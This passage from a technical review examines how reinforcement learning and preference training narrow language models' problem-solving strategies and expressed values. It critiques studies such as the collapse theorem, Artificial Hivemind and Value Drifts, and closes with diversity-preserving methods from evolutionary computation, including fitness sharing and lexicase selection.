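| RLVR also narrows the choice of route | 10% | 81% | 9% | 90% and 10% |

Masking makes the first two policies identical, so any remaining difference must come from how a model chooses among legal moves. The success rates on 500 mazes were as follows.

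| Condition | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sampling | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Illegal moves masked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| Move on the shortest path masked | 3.8% | 4.6% |

RLVR improved normal performance, but the model from before RLVR did much better than the RLVR model when neither could hit a wall. So RLVR reduced mistakes but also made the model's choices among legal moves less useful. Together with the drop in route entropy, this suggests that the model lost alternative routes. However, this comparison doesn't measure variety alone, because a model can also do worse by preferring the wrong legal moves.

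In the last condition, the model had to leave the shortest path at one point. The RLVR-trained model lost 65% of its successes and the earlier model lost 50%, which also suggests that the RLVR-trained model depended more on one route. However, their final scores were too close to tell apart.

RLVR made Qwen3-8B more likely to turn back at dead ends. Across 2,500 of them, its average probability of turning back rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. In mathematics, all four RLVR-trained models also recovered better than the distilled models after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step. A policy can therefore explore fewer routes and still be better at abandoning a bad one. Saha and colleagues did not vary reward density, so the narrowing could come from any part of RLVR.

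### Rare, inaccessible and discarded methods

Suppose a model used diagrams for the odd-number sum in 30% of attempts before training and in 0.1% afterwards. The drop could have several explanations, which we can distinguish by asking the model for a diagram.

| What happened to diagrams | Correct when requested, before training | Correct when requested, after training |
|---|---|---|
| They became rare | 80% | 80% |
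| They became inaccessible | 80% | 5% |
| The model dropped a bad method | 5% | 5% |

Users can still get a rare method by requesting it, but they can't get an inaccessible one, because the model either doesn't attempt it or fails to carry it out. Dropping a bad method does no harm, but someone who tests only the trained model could mistake it for the loss of a good one, since the last two rows differ only before training.

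Sampling a model more times is a poor substitute for asking it to use a particular method. If a model draws a diagram in 0.1% of unprompted attempts, 256 attempts will include no diagram 77% of the time, so pass@k cannot distinguish a rare method from an inaccessible one. BODHI's shared prefixes are closer to a direct request because they start the model partway along a chosen line of reasoning, and masking the shortest path forces it to try another route. Neither test asks for a named method and measures how well the model performs it before and after training.

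*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a harmful contraction left distinct strategies "increasingly inaccessible". According to the abstract, prompting revealed this, but the paper gives no protocol or success rates for the test, so the claim rests on the paper's theory and on indirect signs.

### Strategies as groups that learn together

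Huang and colleagues start from the observation that accuracy in models from two families improved during RLVR and later dropped abruptly. This happened with five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty.

To explain it, they define strategies by how answers respond to training. Let Uᵢ be the direction in which the weights must move to make answer i more likely. If an update reinforces answer j with advantage Aⱼ and learning rate η, the log-probability of answer i changes by about

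Δ log π(i) ≈ η Aⱼ Kᵢⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ

A positive K means that reinforcing one answer also makes the other more likely. Two answers belong to the same strategy if their K is positive and both respond in nearly the same way to updates on every other answer examined. (A further condition ensures that each answer has only one strategy.)

This K measures the spillover that algebra needed to pull ahead in the earlier example of 300 algebraic solutions and 100 diagrams. Huang and colleagues measured K between pairs of correct answers from a seven-billion-parameter model. It was substantially higher for pairs that used the same method than for pairs that used different methods, where it was weak or negative. Reinforcing one algebraic solution should therefore make other algebraic solutions more likely, but have little effect on diagrams or even make them less likely.

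The effect also extends across problems. In the theory, a method becomes more probable when updates on the rest of the training set shift the weights toward it. A sound method that suits only a few problems can end up less probable than one that works on many, even if both always succeed on the problem at hand.

### The collapse theorem and the capacity bound

The collapse theorem covers GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, without a KL penalty. It assumes that training and test problems come from the same distribution, that each update starts from fresh samples, and that test accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1. For answers of length L, it also requires

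η ≪ clipping limit < 1 ≪ L ≪ 1/η ≪ L³

With Huang and colleagues' learning rate (η) of 10⁻⁶ and an answer length (L) of 1,000 tokens, 1/η is a million and L³ is a billion, so the condition holds. By the theorem, the model is then very likely to put nearly all its probability for each problem on one strategy after far fewer than 1,000 updates, and to keep it there until update 1,000,000.

The proof that the policy must concentrate relies on the average advantage over all strategies, which tends to rise and has an upper limit. But under a pass-or-fail reward, two methods that are always right have exactly the same advantage, so any mixture of them reaches the limit. The proof treats exact ties as having probability zero. That is reasonable for methods that differ slightly in reliability, but it excludes the equally good methods whose loss would matter most.

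A second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies, counted over all N test problems:

number of strategies ≥ c · m · N^(P − γ)

Here P is accuracy, m is the smallest number of strategies any problem had at the start, γ is the chance that a strategy for one problem can produce the answer to another, and c is a constant. The idea is that if problems have different answers, a model that solves most of them must do many different things.

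Huang and colleagues argue that the theorems conflict because training reduces the number of strategies until the model can no longer sustain its accuracy. The second theorem doesn't support this step. With 500 problems, 80% accuracy, no shared answers and four equally likely strategies per problem at the start, the theorem's minimum is about 185 strategies in total, and a model with one method for each problem has 500. For example, a model that always uses algebra for the odd-number sum can still always be right.

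The two proofs also use incompatible estimates of how fast a policy changes. Up to constants, probabilities change by a fraction ηL² per update in the collapse proof and by a fraction η in the capacity proof. For the values above, these fractions are 1 and one millionth. A strategy could take over almost immediately under the first estimate, but a thousand updates would change its probability by only about 0.1% under the second. The contradiction meant to explain the fall in accuracy therefore appears even if accuracy never falls.

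The measured K values give a plausible mechanism for concentration, but the theorems do not establish that concentration causes the accuracy drop. One printed answer from a collapsed model suggests another cause, which is that the model has lost the ability to finish. On a physics question, it still uses several methods (relativistic formulas, a nonrelativistic approximation and four-vectors) and reaches the correct option repeatedly, but then fails to stop.

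### An early warning signal

Tracking strategies during training is impractical, so Huang and colleagues propose the *Mirrored Entanglement Index* (MEI). For each of G answers to a prompt, let vᵢ be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's logits. Then

MEI = ‖Σ vᵢ‖² / Σ ‖vᵢ‖²

The index is about 1 if the gradients are unrelated and G if they are identical. The researchers set an alarm at 1.013, three standard deviations above normal for models that had not yet gone through RLVR. In their runs, the index crossed this threshold early in training, before a final surge and the drop in accuracy.

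The threshold of 1.013 is very sensitive: for 16 answers with gradients of equal length, it corresponds to an average cosine similarity of only 0.0009. If the answers split evenly between two methods, with identical gradients within each method and orthogonal ones between them, the index would be 8. An alarm at 1.013 therefore indicates slight alignment. Many strategies may remain, and the alarm can't be used to count them.

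The supporting proof shows that when the logit gradients of two answers converge, their weight gradients converge too. Using the index to warn of strategy loss requires the converse, that converging weight gradients imply converging logit gradients, so the case for the index is empirical. Concentration also does not necessarily lead to failure. Huang and colleagues treat GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, as an exception because its problems share four possible answers and the capacity bound no longer applies.

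All the baseline runs used essentially the same reward, so they cannot show whether sparsity contributed to the collapse. That reward also gave 0.1 to wrong answers in the required format, so it was not purely pass or fail. If one answer in a group earns 0.1 and the other 15 earn nothing, GRPO's usual normalization gives it an advantage of +3.87, the same as a correct answer would get in its place. On hard problems, training could therefore favor whichever method most reliably ends in the right format. Repeating the runs without the 0.1 would show whether this bonus affects the loss of strategies or the later drop in accuracy.

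## Do trained models express a narrower range of values?

The claim that training narrows a model's values can mean that, on questions with no correct answer, one model keeps giving the same answer, different models give the same answer as one another, or models' answers no longer match the spread of opinion among people. In the earlier example, a town can spend a surplus on a park or on paying down debt. Suppose people are evenly split, and we ask two models the question many times.

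| Answers | Varied within each model? | Do the models differ? | Do the pooled answers match people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose the park | no | no | no |
| One always chooses the park, the other the debt | no | yes | yes |
| Both choose each option half the time | yes | no | yes |

Early studies examined these claims separately. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with opinion polls and found that the answers differed substantially from the views of US demographic groups. Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied variety within a model before and after *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained on the reward model's scores. According to Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, Kirk and colleagues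 found that diversity dropped notably during RLHF, after an earlier stage of imitation had preserved it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also cite Murthy and colleagues (2025), who found less conceptual diversity in models after RLHF than in human populations or in models trained only to follow instructions.

### Variety within one model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an openly released model family. Their tests included PRISM, a collection of prompts on value-laden and controversial topics from people in many countries. They measured semantic diversity as the average distance between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. On PRISM, the fully trained reasoning version had lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity.

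The diversity of opinions may have fallen less than the diversity of embeddings, because two short essays with the same structure and vocabulary can have similar embeddings even if one argues for the park and the other for the debt. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that detects whether one text contradicts another. By this measure, the reasoning model's answers to PRISM prompts still contradicted each other on balance, while those of a second version, trained to answer directly, did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several coherent positions or incoherence.

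*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) measured stances more directly. The researchers collected 32 open-ended responses to each of 60 political statements, and a language model scored each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Scores varied less for a model trained with ordinary DPO than for the same kind of model trained with extra weight on entropy, or for the DPO model sampled at a higher temperature. This shows that training and sampling settings affect the spread of stances, but it doesn't show how much training narrowed the original spread.

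A model may also be able to describe a range of answers that it doesn't express. *Instruction-tuned* models are trained to follow requests. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when such models should have chosen evenly among options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. In some cases the favored option's logit led by more than 14, or odds of over a million to one. The same models could state the correct distribution when asked.

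However, narrowing is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that outputs can be more varied than the target distribution, depending on the model and dataset.

### Convergence between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of convergence. The study gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each. For the 25 models reported in detail, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

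Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a better comparison. Replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They therefore measured pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

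| Pairs of replies to the same request | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different ideas, as labeled by a language model | 20% |
| Different ideas, as grouped by embeddings | 32% |
| All pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests | 61% |

The last figure is still two to three times the others, so the critique reduces the measured convergence without eliminating it. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the claim that metaphors about time form two main clusters, the river and the weaver. In the original data, 90.2% of responses used the river and only 3.3% used weaving, with many other metaphors in small numbers. These responses don't form two main clusters, but they still show little variety. Time was also one of the least diverse of the twelve topics tested.

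Neither paper establishes that models' values converge. Asking for a metaphor or a motto tests which ideas a model tends to produce, and a model could use the same river metaphor every time while taking varied positions on taxation. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination by other models' output as possible causes of the convergence in outputs.

### Comparison with people

People also repeat themselves. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so models that favor it may be reproducing human habits. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human responses to their requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they did not use them as a baseline.

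Jiang and colleagues did collect human *judgments*, with 25 people rating each response or comparing each pair, and the raters often disagreed. Reward model scores tracked average human ratings less well among responses that people rated about equally and among those they disagreed about. If a reward model gives different scores to answers that people rate equally, training with a weak KL penalty will favor the highest-scoring one almost exclusively, as the earlier formula for the optimum implies.

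*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) can reduce both the range of valid outputs a model produces and how closely its outputs match a target distribution. The evidence that models' answers don't match people's therefore extends beyond the Hivemind dispute, but a mismatch doesn't always mean a narrower range. A model can misrepresent a population by always giving the majority answer or by splitting its answers evenly among four options.

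### Where in training the range shrinks

Post-training often begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training, such as DPO, comes next, followed by reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers released models from each stage, which helps researchers find the cause of any narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these models, each with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks.

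| Version | Supervised examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Semantic diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ("Think") | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Direct answers ("Instruct") | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only ("RL-Zero") | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. The reasoning version lost most of that diversity while learning to imitate answers from only two other models. The Instruct version learned from more sources, which may explain its smaller loss at that stage. But it started from the reasoning version's supervised checkpoint, so its −38 includes both the earlier collapse and a partial recovery. The two sets of examples also differed in ways other than their number of sources.

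Other work suggests that diversity falls at a different stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's repeated use of a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The stage where diversity falls seems to depend on what each dataset contains.

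In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances instead of embeddings. Throughout training, they asked the models 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward a position. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and had three to eight billion parameters.

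Training on supervised examples quickly changed the stances a model expressed. When a three-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with most of the rise in the first tenth of training. When trained on Alpaca instead, a set of synthetic instructions, the same model became 15 points more supportive of immigration. These shifts matched the examples, since 72% of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was created mainly to teach values.

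Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on two standard datasets then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances. Their figures include exceptions. On climate change, support rose by 20 points with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Both changes are larger than the one Alpaca produced on immigration.

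To test preference training with a clearer signal, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the Llama model's support by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO left it unchanged, which they attribute mainly to its KL penalty. Preference data can therefore change the values a model expresses, but the result depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

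These figures describe a model's average stance, not its range. A model could support immigration in half its answers by taking both sides of every question, or by always supporting some policies and always opposing others.

### How preference data can favor one answer

Slocum and colleagues show how RLHF and DPO can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. The usual model of preferences, called Bradley–Terry, assumes that the share of people who prefer answer a to answer b depends on the difference in reward:

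p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))))

Rearranging gives R(a) − R(b) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. Substituting this gap into the earlier formula for the KL-penalized optimum gives

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the majority answer's share at the optimum is as follows.

| People who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
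| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost exactly 100% |

Slocum and colleagues say β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The optimum reproduces the split among people only when β = 1 and the starting model has no preference of its own.

Some of this amplification may be useful. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random error. Where it is, strengthening the majority preference removes mistakes. But the reward gap is the same whether one rater in five makes a mistake or one person in five sincerely holds a minority view.

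Preference data can also favor familiar answers regardless of their stance. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a *typicality bias* in annotators, who tend to prefer responses to which base models assign higher probability, even among responses matched for correctness. More data would not remove this bias, because a reward model that predicted annotators perfectly would reproduce it.

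A simple calculation shows why a slight bias could matter. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward includes a typicality bonus of α log π₀(y). At the optimum, their ratio becomes

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)]^(1 + α/β)

With α = 0.05, a starting ratio of 3:1 becomes about 5:1 at β = 0.1 and 729:1 at β = 0.01.

Both mechanisms depend on how finely the reward distinguishes between answers, because a pass-or-fail reward that accepted both would not rank them. None of the experiments described here tested this by training one model on graded preference scores and another on pass-or-fail verdicts based on the same judgments.

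### Does lost exploration spread to opinions?

In Olmo 3, the range of expressed values narrowed most during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A loss of exploration cannot explain this, because at those stages the model learned from fixed datasets and did not try out its own answers for reward. A model that stops exploring in mathematics might still become narrower in its opinions, since both come from the same weights.

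The RL-Zero models come closer to testing this. Some of them started from the base model and learned only from rewards for mathematics or code. Karouzos and colleagues measured their answers on all 15 tasks, including PRISM. The RL-Zero models kept at least 71% of the base model's semantic diversity on every task, whereas the reasoning version kept 22% on PRISM. In the Instruct version, the reinforcement learning stage removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's on grade-school mathematics, but only 5% on average across tasks. Both results suggest that rewards for correct answers narrow the rewarded task much more than others.

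The RL-Zero training may have been too weak to have wider effects. These models answered 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the reasoning version. Embedding distance also can't show whether any particular opinion disappeared.

Among the RL-Zero models, the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that more specific rewards reduce diversity more. The training prompts also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of any of the three kinds of density.

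Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, provide some evidence of a wider effect. They asked models to estimate the share of people who would apply a label, such as "hate speech", to a text. If 40% of people applied it and the model estimated 10%, the error was 0.3. They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The table shows the models' average errors across five datasets, on texts that strongly divided people.

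| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, answering directly | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Chat model, asked to reason first | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning model | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Reasoning models did better than chat models in only 18% of matched comparisons on these divisive texts. Reasoning helped the chat models, so reasoning itself was not the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the two kinds of model disagreed and found that reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the labeling guidelines in the same way, while chat models took people's different backgrounds into account. The researchers suggest that training on problems with one right answer may be the cause.

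The evidence for that cause is weak. All but the largest reasoning model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, so most comparisons mix the effects of imitation with those of reinforcement learning. On randomly chosen texts, the results were mixed. Also, the task measures how well a model predicts disagreement among people, which doesn't establish how much the model's own answers vary.

Deliberately training a model to have a consistent character could also narrow the range of values it expresses. The opposing answers in Bhatia and colleagues' study show that training can install a chosen stance, but none of these studies compares otherwise identical models with and without character training. They also don't vary reward timing, resolution or hit rate on its own and then measure values, so the link from reward density to a narrower range of values remains untested. A direct test would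 compare rewards for mathematics in a controlled experiment and sample many answers to the same value-laden questions before and after training.

### When to want one answer and when to want several

For some questions, variety is a fault. If a model refuses to help with a serious crime 99% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once, by the same formula as pass@k. Agreement between models also helps, since a refusal does little good if another model complies. Honesty likewise requires a model not to assert a claim to some users and deny it to others when the evidence is the same.

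A measured loss of diversity can therefore be an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues report a 79% loss for the reasoning version on TruthfulQA, which they group with their tests of value pluralism. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, though, so giving fewer false answers is a gain. But consistency helps only if the repeated answer is right. On this test, the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than the model's single most likely answer, because the models tended to converge on the misconception.

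The case for a range of answers is strongest where informed people disagree because they have different priorities. Slocum and colleagues use the example of how best to reduce income inequality. If 55% of people favor a higher minimum wage and the rest prefer other policies, a model that recommends raising it 99% of the time almost never offers what the other 45% prefer. A model with many users could reinforce the majority view this way. If other models have converged on the same answer, users who switch to them won't find the alternatives there either.

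Even if trained models express a narrower range of values, it does not follow that a model should choose its opinions at random. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways to represent several views. A model can present the range of reasonable answers in one response, adopt a particular perspective on request, or match the distribution of views in a population across many responses. With the third method, someone who asks once how a town should use its surplus might hear only "build the park" and not learn the case for paying down the debt, even if the next user hears it.

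Repeated sampling mainly tests the third kind of representation. A model that always explains both options would give similar answers each time, even though each one covers the full range. Bhatia and colleagues' "neutral" category could include such balanced explanations as well as refusals. They suspect that WildChat's neutrality comes partly from the refusal-style answers of an older chatbot. To measure the range of values a model expresses, researchers would need to count the positions within each answer as well as the differences between answers. They would also need to check whether the model can argue well for a minority position when asked.

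## Methods that preserve diversity, and what they show

A change to training that restores lost diversity gives a clue to what caused the loss. The clue is strongest when the change removes one suspected cause and leaves everything else alone. Many remedies instead push a population or policy back toward variety whenever it narrows. These can work whatever caused the narrowing, so their success doesn't show what the cause was.

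### Dividing reward among similar solutions

In 1987 Goldberg and Richardson developed *fitness sharing*, which lowers an individual's fitness when many others resemble it. As Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998) explain in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, the algorithm divides each individual's fitness by its *niche count*, roughly the number of similar individuals in the population:

shared fitness = f(x) / Σ sh(x, y), where sh(x, y) = max(0, 1 − d(x, y)/σ)

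Here d is the distance between two individuals, and σ is the distance beyond which they no longer share. An identical copy adds 1 to the count, and an individual farther away than σ adds 0.

For example, on the TwoMax function with 30-bit strings, the all-ones and all-zeros strings both have fitness 30. If a population contains eight copies of all-ones and two of all-zeros, each all-ones string has a shared fitness of 30/8 = 3.75 and each all-zeros string has 30/2 = 15. Both groups total 30, so under proportionate selection each can expect half the offspring. Without sharing, the all-ones strings would expect 80%. If one solution had fitness 30 and the other 15, the population with sharing would balance at two copies of the fitter solution for each copy of the other.

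IPS-GRPO, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, applies this rule to identical outcomes by dividing an outcome's reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. Frequency is the number of copies divided by the group size. GRPO's normalization cancels the group size, so dividing by the number of copies gives the same advantages.

Suppose a trainer treats each method for the odd-number sum as a separate outcome, and a group contains six correct algebraic answers and two correct diagrams. Ordinary GRPO makes no update because all the rewards are equal. IPS-GRPO changes the rewards to 1.33 for algebra and 4 for diagrams, which gives advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. The updates stop when the group splits evenly between the two methods. They also stop if all eight answers use algebra, so IPS-GRPO does not reinforce a method that never appears.

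At the balance point, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This suits pass-or-fail rewards, because wrong answers earn zero and so have zero probability. With partial credit, wrong answers can make up most of the output. If two correct answers earn 1 each and a hundred near misses earn 0.1 each, the correct answers make up only 17% of the output. The paper leaves dense rewards to future work.

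The first test of IPS-GRPO used a grid with several equally good regions. In two dimensions, GRPO settled on one of four regions, while IPS-GRPO covered all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution by 89%. In four dimensions, the reduction was 29%. In the second test, HypoSpace, language models generate hypotheses that fit given evidence, and the full list of valid hypotheses is known.

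| Valid hypotheses found | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The figure for causal graphs is the best result from 15 settings, which varied the group size and the cap on how much the method can boost rare outcomes. The other settings gave 17.6% to 42.2%, all above GRPO's result. Weakening the correction sometimes helped. With groups of eight, a tighter cap raised the figure from 27.5% to 42.0%.

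In a third test, the models designed molecules, and the researchers counted the distinct molecules whose reward passed a threshold. On one reward function, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 and REINVENT, an established method, found 5,695. At a stricter threshold the counts were 1,580 and 418, so the greater variety did not lower quality. The two methods differ in more than reward scaling, so the scaling may not account for the whole gain.

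The earlier grid with two equally rewarded endpoints gives a cleaner comparison, because both versions of GRPO had an entropy bonus. Only the version with inverse scaling kept both endpoints, so the bonus alone was not enough. That version balanced the endpoints, but its policy still used only a few of the routes to each one.

Exact repeats are rare in text and images, so *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (DARS; Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides each reward by a count of *similar* outcomes, which restores the full form of fitness sharing. In a navigation task with four equal peaks of reward, GRPO put all its attempts on one peak, while DARS put between 24% and 26% on each. Average reward was 4.59 with DARS and 6.96 with GRPO.

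The lower score comes from sampling the slopes, not from keeping four peaks. DARS aims to sample in proportion to reward, which includes the slopes, and a perfect sampler of that kind would average only about 3.5. Each peak is about 7.1 high, so a policy that visited only the four summits, equally often, would average about 7.1.

Fitness sharing and DARS both require someone to decide how close two solutions must be to count as similar. Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of this distance, σ, fitness sharing's major flaw, because it requires knowing in advance how far apart the good solutions are. DARS has the same difficulty. If its similarity range is very narrow, no two outcomes share reward. If the range is very wide, every reward shrinks equally and normalization cancels the change.

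### When a diversity rule works

Sudholt reviews proofs about which rules allow a population to find both solutions to TwoMax. All the proofs start from the same simple algorithm, which usually loses one solution.

| Added rule | Does the population find both solutions? |
|---|---|
| No two identical strings | Almost never, unless the population is large |
| No two strings with equal fitness | Almost never |
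| Deterministic crowding | Usually, with more than a few individuals |
| Fitness sharing, at least three individuals | Yes |
| Clearing, in a large enough population | Yes |

The first rule fails because strings can differ without representing different solutions. Once the population has found all-zeros, it can fill up with strings that contain a single 1, which are all distinct but on the same hill. Similarly, a language model can write a hundred solutions that are worded differently but all use algebra. The second rule fails because strings at many heights on one hill displace strings of equal height on the other.

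In *deterministic crowding*, an offspring can replace only its own parent (the more similar one if it has two), and only if it scores at least as well. Each line of descent therefore climbs its own hill, regardless of how well the others are doing. Since a line is equally likely to end at either solution, ten lines find both with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻⁹, or 99.8%. *Clearing* lets only the best individuals in each neighborhood keep their fitness and sets the fitness of the rest to zero, so the rest can drift until some of them reach the other hill.

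The nearest counterpart of crowding in policy training is to train several models separately. If each run were equally likely to settle on algebra or diagrams, ten runs would also preserve both methods 99.8% of the time. If nine runs in ten settled on algebra, they would preserve both 65% of the time. This approach uses ten times as much compute, and it preserves variety only between models.

### Keeping test scores separate

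Researchers who evolve computer programs usually score each one on many test cases. Tournament selection compares programs by their total error, while *lexicase selection* considers one test at a time. To choose a parent, lexicase selection puts the tests in random order, keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first test, then keeps the best of those on the second, and continues until one program is left or the tests run out. It breaks any remaining tie at random.

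| Program | Error on test 1 | Error on test 2 | Error on test 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Program A wins every tournament it enters. Under lexicase selection, it never becomes a parent because some specialist always beats it on the first test. B, C and D each become the parent a third of the time.

Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2016), in *Effects of Lexicase and Tournament Selection on Diversity Recovery and Maintenance*, started lexicase and tournament selection from the same populations of 1,000 programs, with 100 runs per method from each population. They measured diversity as the share of distinct error patterns. On one of two programming problems, populations that began with more than 90% distinct patterns fell to about 50% within ten generations under tournament selection, but stayed diverse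 under lexicase selection. When populations began below 15%, lexicase selection raised the median above 50% within eight generations, while diversity stayed low under tournament selection.

Both rules used the same test results, so the amount of feedback cannot explain the difference. This suggests that dense feedback may do less harm than summing it into one total. But the rules also treat copies differently. In a population with 98 copies of B and one each of C and D, all the totals are equal, so tournament selection picks C about 1% of the time. Lexicase selection still picks C a third of the time because it has fitness sharing built in, with the 98 copies of B splitting the selections that go to test 1's specialists.

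*Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) reports that both performance and diversity got worse when the researchers prevented lexicase selection from choosing specialists, which supports the idea that total scores do harm by hiding specialists. *Epsilon-Lexicase Selection for Regression* (2019) found higher diversity with lexicase methods than with random selection, so lexicase selection must add some diversity as well as remove less of it. Summing scores is not always harmful. *DALex* (2024) obtains lexicase-like selection from sums that weight the tests differently each time, so the harm may come from using one fixed total.

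It is also unclear whether programmers need lexicase selection to get good solutions. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) points out that tournament selection improves too when it uses only a subset of the tests, and that it runs much faster.

The idea does not carry over directly to a single policy. Suppose a trainer grades essays for accuracy, clarity and originality, and picks one of these at random for each update. On average, the policy gradient is then the same as if the trainer had rewarded the mean of the three grades, apart from the effects of GRPO's normalization. A population can keep a specialist for each criterion, but a single policy averages the updates together. A closer counterpart would reward only the best attempts on the chosen criterion and split a fixed amount of credit among them. In the table above, A would then earn nothing, and B, C and D would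 earn the same on average. None of the training methods below assigns credit this way.

### Keeping mediocre solutions

Most selection rules are designed to raise the population's average fitness. Hutter, in *Fitness Uniform Selection to Preserve Genetic Diversity*, argues that a search needs only one excellent individual, so the rest of the population need not be good. His method, *fitness uniform selection*, picks a random fitness value between the lowest and highest in the population, then copies the individual closest to it. The best type can never take over, because individuals at every level of fitness continue to be selected.

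Hutter shows the benefit of preserving diversity with a problem in which two features are useful only together. Individuals with neither feature score 3, those with one score 1 or 2, and those with both score 4. Each feature occurs in a small fraction Δ of random individuals. Standard selection discards individuals with one feature, so it has to find both at once, which takes about 1/Δ² attempts. Fitness uniform selection keeps them and, without crossover, finds both features in about 4/Δ to 5/Δ attempts. With Δ = 0.01, that is 400 to 500 attempts instead of 10,000.

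This rule works better with a finely graded score, which gives it more levels to protect. A pass-or-fail score has only two levels, so half the selections go to failures. The rule also doesn't protect different solutions that score the same. If solutions using algebra and solutions using diagrams both score 1, they share a level, and either kind can disappear from it by chance.

*MAP-Elites* preserves diversity by dividing the range of possible behaviors into cells and keeping the best individual found in each. In a maze task, for example, each cell could be a place where a robot stops. A robot that stopped in a dead end could then replace only a worse robot that had stopped in the same dead end. Novelty search, which rewards unfamiliar behavior, has no such fixed cells.

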